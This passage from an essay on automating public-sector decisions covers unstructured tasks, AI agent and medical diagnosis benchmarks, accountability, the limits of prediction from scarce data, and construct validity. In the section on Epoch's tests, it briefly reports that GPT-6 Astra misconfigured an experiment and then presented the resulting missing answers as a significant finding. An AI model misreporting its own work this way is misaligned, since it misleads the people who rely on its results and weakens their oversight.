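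Any of these restrictions would make the selective labels problem worse. Because some judges were more lenient than others, researchers could estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. If every decision followed one cut-off, the court would never release anyone above it and could not discover that the score had begun to overstate their risk. A court that automated bail would have to create some variation deliberately, for example by releasing a few randomly chosen defendants just above the cut-off.

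## Unstructured tasks and whether they still need a human

Officials use a bail score to answer one narrow question from a short list of facts, but many official tasks are less clearly defined. Suppose a council's repairs office gets 200 messages a day from tenants, including emails, voice messages and photographs of mould, and an officer decides which homes to deal with first. Nobody has written down how she decides. Under Young, Bullock and Lecy's rule, this task is unstructured, so AI should only support her. Management researchers developed the idea of unstructured tasks in the 1960s and 1970s, when computers could do little beyond what a programmer had spelled out.

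### Programmed and non-programmed decisions

In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Herbert Simon called a decision programmed if it was repetitive and an organisation had a definite procedure for it, as with reordering office supplies. A non-programmed decision was new, unusually important, or too complex for such a procedure. Simon saw the two as ends of a continuum. He also divided decision-making into phases: noticing that a decision is needed, working out possible responses, and choosing one.

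G. Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton built on these phases in a 1971 article on management information systems. They called a problem structured if people could specify all three phases, unstructured if they could specify none, and semi-structured if they could specify one or two. A computer could solve structured problems by itself. For the others, they proposed "decision support systems", which would help a manager without taking over the decision.

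Simon, Gorry and Scott Morton did not think the boundary between structured and unstructured tasks was permanent. Simon expected programs that search by rules of thumb to handle non-programmed decisions too. Gorry and Scott Morton pointed out that reordering stock had required a skilled and well-paid manager until better models made it routine.

The sociologist Charles Perrow split the idea into two parts in 1967. He asked how often workers meet exceptions (the task's variety), and whether they can resolve them by systematic analysis or must rely on experience and intuition (its analysability). Crowston and Bolici applied both dimensions to machine learning in 2020. The examples in this table are illustrative.

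| Exceptions | Analysable? | Example | Expectation in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Yes | Renewing a parking permit | Very easy to automate |
| Few | No | Judging from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous | Increasingly possible, as systems learn complex patterns |
| Many | Yes | Calculating tax for companies with unusual structures | Problematic, because the training examples may be incomplete |
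| Many | No | Diagnosing a rare disease | Difficult |

### The argument for keeping a human

The traditional argument starts from the premise that a programmer must write out a procedure to automate a task. Since nobody can write one for an unstructured task, a human has to decide, and a computer can at most help.

The premise was close to true in 1971. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had observed a few years earlier that people know more than they can tell. The repairs officer may recognise a dangerous leak from a tenant's description without being able to list the signs she relies on, and without that list a programmer can't code the task.

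Machine learning makes the list unnecessary. Developers collect many inputs with the right answers, and a training program adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers closely match the right ones. The trained system is still a procedure a computer can carry out, but no person wrote it and it is very hard to read. The traditional argument therefore fails at its first step, because it assumes that if nobody can write a procedure down, the procedure cannot exist.

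An unstructured task has no written procedure to check, so an auditor has to compare a learned system's answers with answers already known to be good, such as confirmed diagnoses or work by experienced professionals. To automate such a task responsibly, an agency needs to be able to recognise a good answer, even if it can't describe how to reach one.

### Three meanings of "unstructured"

People call a task unstructured for three different reasons, and the repairs office has all of them.

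A task can be unstructured because its inputs are messy. Older software could use a photograph of a damp wall or a rambling voice message only after a clerk had typed in the relevant facts. Current models can interpret text, images and speech. Some tasks are unstructured only in this sense. A handwritten application for a parking permit is hard for conventional software to read, but once someone has read it, fixed rules determine the answer.

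The office also has no written procedure for judging urgency. Two messages may both mention water near a light fitting, but the officer may see that only one describes a danger. A model could learn to judge urgency from past cases with known results, or a general-purpose language model could attempt it without local examples.

Finally, the council may not have settled what the office is trying to achieve. If the office can afford 40 repairs this week, it could start with the dampest homes, with families who have small children, or with the leaks that will cost most if left alone. A model can rank the repairs even if nobody has chosen among these aims, but the ranking will favour some tenants over others on grounds the council never approved.

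The rule covers unsettled goals under a separate condition, outcomes that are hard to define. An agency can have unsettled goals even when its data are clean and its procedures are written down. The case for treating unstructured tasks differently must therefore rest on messy inputs and missing procedures. Recent tests show that neither is a general technical barrier any longer, although systems are still unreliable at many of these tasks.

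### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work using software tools, can complete real freelance projects. It contains 240 projects, each with a client's brief, input files and the work a paid professional delivered. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. In another, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree care company and supplies only a recorded voiceover. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and count the project as automated if the agent's is at least as good.

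When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the record rose to 15.8% within eight months. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The other two leading models in Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%.

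Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety gave agents more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project in the tests that produced the 15.8% result. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work until the second agent approved it or the money ran out.

Nobody has written a procedure for making an advertisement that builds trust in a tree care company. An agent that does such work as well as a professional in two projects out of five shows that a machine can do it. But the agent fails in the other three, so a client would still have to check its work.

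The degree of structure doesn't explain these failures very well. Agents could produce digital art in minutes, although it has no single right answer. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents still couldn't transcribe music in its tests, even though a transcription can be checked against the recording. Project length doesn't explain the failures well either, since projects that took professionals longer were no harder for the agents.

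Some evidence supports the older view that unstructured tasks still need a human. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The best two models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples.

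A pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models shows why judgement matters. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up, even if no checklist told them to.

Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision, so a score of 65% does not mean that the models completed 65% of the tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and again none met the standard for employees. But Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, from the first test because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Lack of structure therefore still makes failure more likely, but an agency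 has to test the particular task to find out how likely.

The projects in the freelance index also differ from government work. Each project starts with a finished brief, whereas an official often has to find out what the problem is. The client can reject a poor ring design and hire someone else, but a tenant can't take a poor decision to another council. The index measures the quality of the agent's work, not whether the agent treats people fairly.

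Good work can be hard to recognise. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it so that its overall pass rate on earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. On a newer model, GPT-5.5, the judge passed 17.9% of the projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it. An agency that lets a model handle unstructured work would therefore still need people to examine some of the results closely.

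### Difficult diagnoses

Diagnosing a rare disease involves many exceptions and has low analysability. Crowston and Bolici expected this combination to make automation difficult. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of this task in the journal *Science*, which it announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the possible diagnoses and settle on one.

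The study used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO was right in 83% of them. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that physicians who could use textbooks and search the internet were right in 36%, and those without references in 22%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Its estimated costs were also one-third to one-half of the physicians', partly because it ordered fewer unnecessary tests.

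The physicians were generalists. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that specialists or a team would usually handle such difficult cases in practice, and that the study did not include them. The gap of 47 percentage points is good evidence that the system can beat a generalist working alone, but it doesn't show how the system compares with a hospital team. According to the same report, much of the improvement came from the underlying general-purpose models, and Microsoft's panel method added to it. If so, other developers' systems may soon do about as well.

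Other studies have found that models do badly at the earlier steps of diagnosis. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, tested 21 language models on a series of clinical scenarios. Given all the relevant facts, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but the models often failed to draw up a good list of possible diagnoses beforehand. Doctors use that list to decide which tests to order.

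This seems to conflict with Microsoft's result, since MAI-DxO had to choose its own questions and tests. The different set-ups probably explain much of the conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* notes that the researchers in the chatbot study had switched off web search and reasoning, the models' ability to work through a problem before answering. Their result is a fair warning about basic chatbots but weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The studies also measured different things, and a system can start with a poor list of possible diagnoses yet still reach the right one.

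In another study, published in *Science* in April 2026, a language model did better than doctors on emergency room cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) explains that the model worked from text alone, while a doctor also has to deal with images, sounds and nonverbal cues. The model gave a second opinion on the diagnosis. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, stressed that this was different from making decisions in real time or managing patients.

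Managing a patient takes longer than diagnosing a disease and depends on how the patient changes. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients whose measurements are identical at one moment. One is recovering and ready to go home, while the other is getting worse and will soon need critical care. A system that uses only the measurements from that moment gives both patients the same prediction. Including earlier measurements could prevent this mistake, so the example is an objection to a particular design, not to automation in general.

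The simulated cases did not show whether patients would live longer or recover faster (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Until there are results from such studies, the evidence that machines can diagnose a disease is much stronger than the evidence that they can safely take charge of treatment.

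### Authority and accountability

Even if a machine is better at a task, a human may still need to decide, because only a human has the authority or because someone has to answer for the result. Neither reason depends on how well the machine performs.

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) makes authority central to the choice between automation and collaboration. It describes a physician who prescribes steroids for a diabetic patient's painful knee. An AI system suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician stays in control and may answer that relieving severe pain matters more, or may change the prescription if they hadn't known about the diabetes.

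They also connect human control with how structured a task is. They argue that automation works best in well-defined contexts, such as checking for drug interactions, and that humans are most needed where the context is not yet defined or can't be, as in general diagnosis. Microsoft's results weaken the claim that humans are more able in such contexts, because its system outperformed physicians at general diagnosis. The claim that humans should keep control there needs a separate justification.

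Legal authority is not a reason to require a human for unstructured decisions. A parking fine uses the power of the state against a person just as a refused licence does, yet few people want an official to consider every parking fine. Legislatures can also give legal effect to decisions that no official has considered individually, as Finland and Sweden have done. An agency must obey a law that reserves a decision for a human, but that doesn't explain why the law should reserve unstructured decisions in particular.

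Accountability is a stronger reason to keep a human involved. When a decision goes wrong, the person harmed may want someone to explain it, put it right and bear some of the consequences. But putting a human in charge of each case can lead to many more errors when the human is much less accurate than the machine.

Suppose a system with Microsoft's accuracy diagnoses 100 difficult cases and gets 83 right. A physician who must make the final decision changes 20 of its answers. She corrects 5 of the 17 mistakes, changes 10 right answers to wrong ones, and replaces 5 wrong answers with other wrong ones. That leaves 83 + 5 − 10 = 78 correct diagnoses, so having an accountable physician has led to five fewer correct diagnoses. A specialist might fix more answers than she makes wrong, which would be a good reason to involve one even if accountability didn't matter.

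The physician could avoid the loss by approving everything, but then she would be responsible for judgements she did not make. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Current tools make the problem worse. Sokol and colleagues argue that most medical "decision support" gives doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their own and does little to help them reason.

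A hospital can also make someone accountable for the system as a whole, much as a medical laboratory's director already answers for the machines that count blood cells, though nobody recounts every sample by hand. The person responsible for a diagnostic system could decide where to use it, have experts examine a sample of its answers, explain failures to patients and withdraw it if it performs badly, while the hospital would pay compensation.

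That person may have trouble correcting a learned system, because it has no faulty rule for a programmer to find and change. Crowston and Bolici recall that Google's image-labelling software once labelled a Black user as a gorilla, and that engineers reportedly found no better fix than removing the label "gorilla". Whoever is accountable for a learned system therefore needs the power to switch it off, and the organisation needs enough trained staff to do the work without it.

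People who object to a decision may still want a human to reconsider it. A right to object like the one in Austria's reform gives them that review without requiring a human to make every initial decision, which leaves officials more time for each disputed case.

A human has a clearer role when the decision depends on what someone wants. The patient with the painful knee may accept a risk of high blood sugar to walk at a daughter's wedding, or may prefer to put up with the pain. The physician needs to find out which the patient prefers, even if a machine predicts the effects of steroids perfectly. The patient could also tell a machine, as long as the patient makes the choice and the treatment follows it.

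In the repairs office, councillors should decide how much weight to give damp homes, small children and future costs, because tenants can vote them out. At present the officer decides this informally, one message at a time, and hardly anyone can see how. The councillors could set the priorities in public and let a tested model rank the messages by them. Keeping the officer in charge of every message would make the choice of priorities more accountable only if the council also told her which priorities to apply.

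## What scarce data does to the choice

A council can settle its priorities in public and still have too few past cases to tell which tenants are most at risk. Young and colleagues treat scarce data as another reason to use AI only to support a human. That makes sense if people do better than software with little data, but whether they do depends on what data is scarce.

### Four kinds of scarcity

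Suppose a city's housing office hears from 1,000 tenants a year who are behind on rent, and it wants its caseworkers to spend their time on the households most likely to lose their homes. The office's data can be inadequate in four ways.

| What is scarce | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | The office opened last month and has 40 files | Waiting, or using files from similar cities |
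| Cases with the outcome of interest | Only 20 of the 1,000 tenants lost their homes | Many more years of files, or files from many cities |
| Cases like the present one | The city's largest employer has just closed, which never happened before | Experience from elsewhere |
| Facts about the person | The file doesn't mention that a tenant's sister has offered to pay the arrears | Asking the tenant |

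A large archive can still contain few cases with the outcome of interest. If 20 tenants in 1,000 lose their homes, software that predicts no one will lose their home is right 98% of the time but identifies none of the 20. Selective labels reduce the evidence further, because the office can't tell which of the tenants it helped would have lost their homes without help.

*Distribution shift* occurs when new cases differ from those in the records. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2024) warn in *Bridging the gap* that it can make a system perform much worse in use than in testing. For example, a model that learned to predict unemployment from old records may fail once the labour market changes. They add that public agencies often lack the technical staff to notice.

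More data would relieve some of these shortages but not others. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the outcome, X the recorded facts and f(X) the prediction. The first term after the equals sign is *irreducible error*, or how much outcomes vary among people with identical files. The last term is *learning error*, or how far the prediction is from the average outcome of people with that file.

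Adding more cases reduces only the learning error. Recording more facts about each person reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because fewer past cases match any given combination of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 combinations, more than the number of tenants the office hears from in a year.

### Overfitting

A system with few cases and many facts about each tends to *overfit*, meaning it learns accidental features of past cases that don't recur in new ones. Suppose the office has files on only six households, three of which lost their homes, and each file contains 100 yes-or-no facts. Suppose also that none of these facts is related to eviction and each is as likely to be yes as no.

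Six households can produce 64 patterns of answers to a yes-or-no question. In two of those patterns, all the evicted households have one answer and all the others have the opposite. Each irrelevant fact therefore has a 1 in 32 chance of looking like a perfect predictor. Among 100 such facts, the office should expect about three to look like perfect predictors, with a 96% chance of at least one.

A program that searched for the best predictor might find that the households that lost their homes were the ones that had applied on even-numbered dates. That rule would be right about all six past households and about half of the new ones. With 20 households instead of six, an irrelevant fact would have only a 1 in 524,000 chance of matching perfectly, although many could still match fairly well by luck.

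In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) describes a study in which researchers predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and college grades. They weighted the measures to fit the students' actual grades as closely as possible. The predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with those grades, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they tested fitted weights on students left out of the fitting, the correlation fell to 0.57.

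### People also learn from few cases

Software trained on only six case files may overfit, for example by treating even-numbered dates as a sign of danger. That is a good reason not to let it decide who gets help, but it is an equally good reason not to show its results to a caseworker, who could be misled by the same false pattern. Scarce data is therefore a reason to choose decision support only if the caseworker knows something useful from other sources and can tell when the advice is bad.

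Human experts also need many cases. Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who study expert intuition, cite an estimate that chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take a decade of serious play to acquire. Chess players find out within hours whether a move was good. If a caseworker handled 200 of the housing office's files a year, about four would end in eviction, or 40 in a decade, and the caseworker might never hear about some of them.

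In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared "clinical" prediction, in which an expert judges the information, with "statistical" prediction, in which a formula combines it. He found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the formula did at least as well in all of them. Twenty-five years later, Dawes could find no study in which experts had done better from the same information.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found statistical methods somewhat more accurate than clinicians' judgement. In general medicine, simple diagnostic rules have rarely beaten doctors' judgement, probably because the rules and the doctors differ in how readily they diagnose a disease.

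Most of these formulas were fitted to past cases, so they don't show what happens when cases are scarce. Dawes showed that a formula doesn't need past cases. An expert names the facts that matter and says whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. The formula then puts the facts on a common scale and adds them with equal weights.

Suppose two applicants to a graduate programme have test scores of 750 and 680 and college grades of 3.3 and 3.7. If the average applicant scores 650 and a typical deviation is 50 points, the test scores become +2 and +0.6. If the average grade is 3.5 and a typical deviation is 0.2, the grades become −1 and +1. Adding each applicant's two numbers gives 1.0 and 1.6, so the formula ranks the applicant with the better grades higher. To use it, the office needs the averages and deviations but no data on how past students turned out.

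Dawes compared this method with human judges and with fitted weights. The figures are correlations with the actual outcome.

| Prediction | People | Facts used | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students' grades | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

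Fitted weights beat equal weights only in the psychiatric study, which had 78 patients for each fact. According to Dawes, equal weights do at least as well as fitted ones when there are fewer than about 15 to 20 cases per fact. Equal weights beat the average judge in every row, including the two with few cases, where a human would decide under the rule.

Some of these comparisons are weak tests of human judgment. The judges who predicted the grades were other graduate students, and the figure for the professors' ratings rests on only 23 applicants. The psychiatric comparison is fairer because it involved 29 clinical psychologists doing something close to their normal work. Five of them beat equal weights, but none beat the fitted formula.

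Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, reached a similar result with an even simpler rule called "take the best." It compares two options on the most reliable fact and moves to the next most reliable only if they don't differ on the first. In 1999 Gigerenzer and two colleagues tested it on 20 problems, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. On the cases used to build the formula, a standard fitted formula was right 77% of the time and take the best 75%. On new cases, the formula was right 68% of the time and take the best 71%.

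Gigerenzer and Dawes draw different lessons from such results. Dawes wants institutions to replace expert judgement with formulas because people combine information badly. Gigerenzer thinks that people often use simple rules, such as take the best, and that their intuition can be good when the rule suits the problem. If he is right, a caseworker who asks only whether the landlord has gone to court may predict evictions well. But the office could write that question down and apply it to everyone, so there is little reason to have a person decide each case even if Gigerenzer is right about intuition.

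### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for human judgement. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, and no amount of data on the professor's habits would reveal its effect, but anyone can work it out from general knowledge.

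A tenant's file might omit that she starts a well-paid job on Monday or that her landlord has promised to wait. A caseworker who talks to her can find this out. The argument therefore applies where facts about the person are missing or where no past case is like the present one, but it is weak where the office just has few files.

How unusual the extra fact must be to justify an override depends on how accurate the formula is. When a prediction is yes or no, an override is right whenever the formula is wrong. If the formula is right 90% of the time, a caseworker should override it only if the fact is more than nine times as common in cases the formula gets wrong as in cases it gets right. If scarce data leaves the formula right only 60% of the time, the fact need only be more than one and a half times as common. This gives the rule some support, because a caseworker's additional knowledge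 should change the answer more often when the formula is weaker.

As Meehl also warned, people too often think they have found a "broken leg", a rare fact that justifies overriding the algorithm. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made this mistake, and only a few made good use of facts that the algorithm lacked.

A cancer study that Dawes describes suggests another way to use expertise. Doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each sample and then rated each case's severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did.

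In this arrangement the human supports the formula, the reverse of decision support as the rule describes it. The housing office could have a caseworker interview each tenant, record whether a relative can help and how hostile the landlord is, and then rank the tenants by a simple sum of these factors. This would use the caseworker's ability to find missing facts while avoiding her inconsistency in weighing them. The office could let her override the sum if she names a decisive fact that it leaves out.

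### Thousands of facts and poor predictions

Adding facts and cases also has limits, as a large scientific competition showed. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a long-running survey of American children born around 2000. The organisers had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They gave researchers the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and asked them to predict the rest.

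The 160 teams predicted six outcomes, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent would lose a job. The organisers scored the predictions by R², which compares a model's squared errors with the squared errors from predicting the average for everyone. A score of 0 means no improvement over the average, and 1 means perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average, because the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89.

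A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. For evictions, the errors were largest for the families who were evicted, the ones a housing office most needs to find.

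Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, checked whether the organisers had just picked six difficult outcomes. They used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median improvement over a single-variable formula was 0.01. Stable characteristics were much easier to predict, with R² values of 0.62 for a teenager's height and 0.53 for household income.

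An agency's own system could do better or worse than this. Agencies often have many more cases but know less about each person. They also tend to predict weeks or months ahead, whereas these researchers predicted six years ahead, which leaves much more time for a person's circumstances to change.

Neither study had social workers make the same predictions, so neither shows whether people would have beaten the models. Lundberg and colleagues offer some evidence on what a person might have added. They interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children's grades were far from the best model's prediction.

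Lola (all names are pseudonyms) had an average grade of 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, although the model predicted 3.04. Her mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but a neighbour and her grandparents looked after her. Hennessey's average was 1.25, well below the predicted 2.71. At age nine she had answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. That was the lowest answer available, and it greatly understated how badly they got on. A perceptive caseworker who visited the girls might have noticed what the survey did not record.

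No caseworker or algorithm could have predicted what happened to Bella and Charles, because it happened after the survey's last visit. Bella began to struggle at school after her father died. The model predicted that Charles would average 3.15, but he got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. His grades recovered once his mother made him work upstairs.

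Even the stories of Lola and Hennessey are weak evidence that people predict better than algorithms. The researchers heard the stories after the outcomes were known, when it is easier to see which facts mattered. A caseworker would also have met children who did badly despite having devoted grandparents. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, and they advise decision-makers to expect inaccurate predictions from both humans and algorithms.

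For some outcomes, one good question is as useful for prediction as millions of records. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. One group of models learned from government records on 4 million people, and another from a survey with only 987 known outcomes.

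The survey models did at least as well. The organisers scored models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the people who have a child and wrongly flags few others. The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best model using government records scored 0.59. The best survey score fell to 0.63 after the organisers adjusted for the higher share of new parents in the survey.

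The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether they intended to have a child. That question alone produced a score of 0.64 before the adjustment. For the models using government records, adding cases beyond about 100,000 hardly helped. An office in a similar position should spend money on asking tenants better questions before buying more records, and it may not need a caseworker to judge the answers.

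Poor predictions can still improve decisions. An office with time for only 50 households needs a better ranking than its present one, and the bail studies suggest imperfect algorithms can provide one. But if neither people nor software can predict an outcome much better than chance, giving the decision to a caseworker only hides the problem. The office could instead help every tenant whose landlord has already gone to court, which requires much less prediction.

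### Models that need few local cases

Developers can train a system on other data and use it where local cases are few. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2025, is a neural network for tables of data. Its developers trained it on millions of artificial tables containing many kinds of relationship between facts and outcomes. A user supplies a small table of past cases and the new cases, and the network predicts the missing outcomes without further training.

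On tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN beat all earlier methods by a wide margin. In one comparison, in 2.8 seconds it outperformed a combination of its strongest competitors that had been tuned for four hours. A third version came out in 2026. Cantrell and colleagues think such models might improve on the results they got but did not test them, so nobody yet knows how much they would help predict life outcomes.

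A general-purpose language model needs no local cases. It could judge how urgent a tenant's case is from their letter and rent account, because it would already have learned from its training text that a court summons is more serious than one late payment. Dawes relied on experts for that kind of knowledge, and a language model can now supply some of it. The office could also ask the model to list facts for an equal-weight formula, and staff could correct the list before using it.

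Language models also weaken the broken-leg argument. The older formulas could use only the facts that someone had put in them, whereas a language model can read that a tenant starts a new job on Monday and infer what that means for her rent. The model still has to receive the fact, so a caseworker who visits the flat keeps her advantage if she notices something that nobody wrote down, though she could write it down for the model.

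Results so far suggest that these models help most where the answer depends on general knowledge. Microsoft's diagnostic system, which uses general-purpose models, beat physicians on difficult diseases that any one hospital seldom sees. The patients already had the disease, and the right questions and tests could reveal it. In the 2024 Dutch competition, teams had to predict future events from records that lacked important facts. A language model that one team adapted to the task scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of a conventional method. Present models are much stronger, but they still can't recover an intention that is missing from the records.

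### Too few cases to test

Even when an office no longer needs local cases to build a system, it still needs them to find out whether the system works. Good results on a benchmark or in another city don't show how well a model handles this city's landlords, courts and tenants.

Suppose the housing office tests a language model on last year's files, and it flags 16 of the 20 households that lost their homes. That is 80%, but a sample of 20 is too small to give a precise estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard method, gives a 95% range of about 58% to 92% for the model's true detection rate, so the model could miss anywhere from about one in twelve such households to more than two in five.

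The range narrows slowly as the number of evictions grows.

| Households that lost their homes | Caught by the model | 95% range | Years of files, at 20 evictions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% | 3 months |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 1 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 5 |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | 20 |

The other 980 tenants hardly help with this question. We can use them to measure how often the model raises false alarms, but not how many evictions it misses. Researchers face the same problem in larger tests. Sivak and colleagues tested their best survey model on 395 people, of whom only about 87 had a child. The model scored 0.76, with a 95% range of 0.68 to 0.83.

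This uncertainty alone isn't a reason to prefer the caseworkers, since the office probably knows even less about how many evictions they would catch. Suppose a caseworker judges the same files without knowing the outcomes and catches 14 of the 20 evictions. The model found four households that she missed, and she found two that it missed. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 69% of the time, so the office can't tell from these files which is better.

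It could learn more from a silent trial, in which the model assesses new cases but caseworkers decide without seeing its answers. Decision support is a poor way to collect this evidence, because once caseworkers have seen the advice, their decisions no longer show what they would have done alone. A silent trial also tests the model on current cases, which matters if, for example, the city's largest employer has just closed, but it can't remove the problem of selective labels.

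Cities could also pool their results. Twenty cities of this size would have about 400 evictions a year, enough to estimate the average share the model catches to within about four percentage points. The average could still mislead an individual city. If the model caught 90% of evictions in half the cities and 70% in the others, the average would be 80%, and a city with only 20 evictions of its own would have trouble telling which group it was in.

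## Outcomes that are hard to define

Under Young, Bullock and Lecy's rule, an outcome that is hard to define is another reason to use AI only as support. Twenty cities can pool their eviction files because they all mean much the same thing by an eviction, but a child protection agency has no outcome that clear to count. Its purpose is to keep children safe, yet its files mostly record what adults did, such as who called the hotline, which families staff visited and which children went into foster care.

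### Four problems in one condition

Suppose a teacher calls a child protection hotline about a six-year-old boy with a bruised arm, and a worker has to decide whether to send an investigator. Whether an adult is hurting the boy is a well-defined outcome, but nobody has measured it, and the agency may never learn the answer.

Developers who want to train a system on past calls need an outcome for every case, so they use a proxy that the agency records, such as whether anyone called about the child again. This proxy can be wrong because an abused child may prompt no second call, while a hostile neighbour may call several times about a child who is safe.

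Goals can also conflict. An investigation might protect the boy, but it might also frighten an innocent family, and it would take up hours that another child needs. Everyone at the agency may agree that all of this matters and still not know how much distress to innocent families is acceptable to find one more abused child.

Finally, people may disagree about what a good result is. One child welfare worker sees an empty fridge as neglect, while another sees poverty and thinks the family needs money rather than an investigation. In 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked". A chess problem is "tame", because anyone can check whether a move gives checkmate. How people describe a wicked problem depends on what they would do about it, so there is no definitive way to state it. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and no test shows that the work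 is finished.

Better records would help when an outcome isn't measured, and a better proxy would help when the current one is misleading. But the agency would still have to decide how to weigh safety against intrusion, and whether an empty fridge counts as neglect.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social status, which they call *constructs*. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these methods of measurement to computer systems and argues that many unfair results come from a mismatch between a construct and the way developers measure it.

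Jacobs and Wallach ask two questions about any measure. The first is *reliability*, or whether the measure gives similar results for similar inputs. Many US school districts rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, and one experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the measure was unreliable. The second is *construct validity*, or whether the results mean what people take them to mean. Construct validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The last column of this table applies them to repeat hotline calls as a measure of harm.

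| Aspect | Question | Repeat calls as a measure of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Broadly, since abuse often leads to calls |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, it misses unreported harm and counts false alarms |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Compare it with doctors' findings |
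| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | Perhaps how often teachers and police see the family |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that developers didn't build into it? | Check later injuries |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers expect of the construct? | Calls should fall after help that makes children safer |
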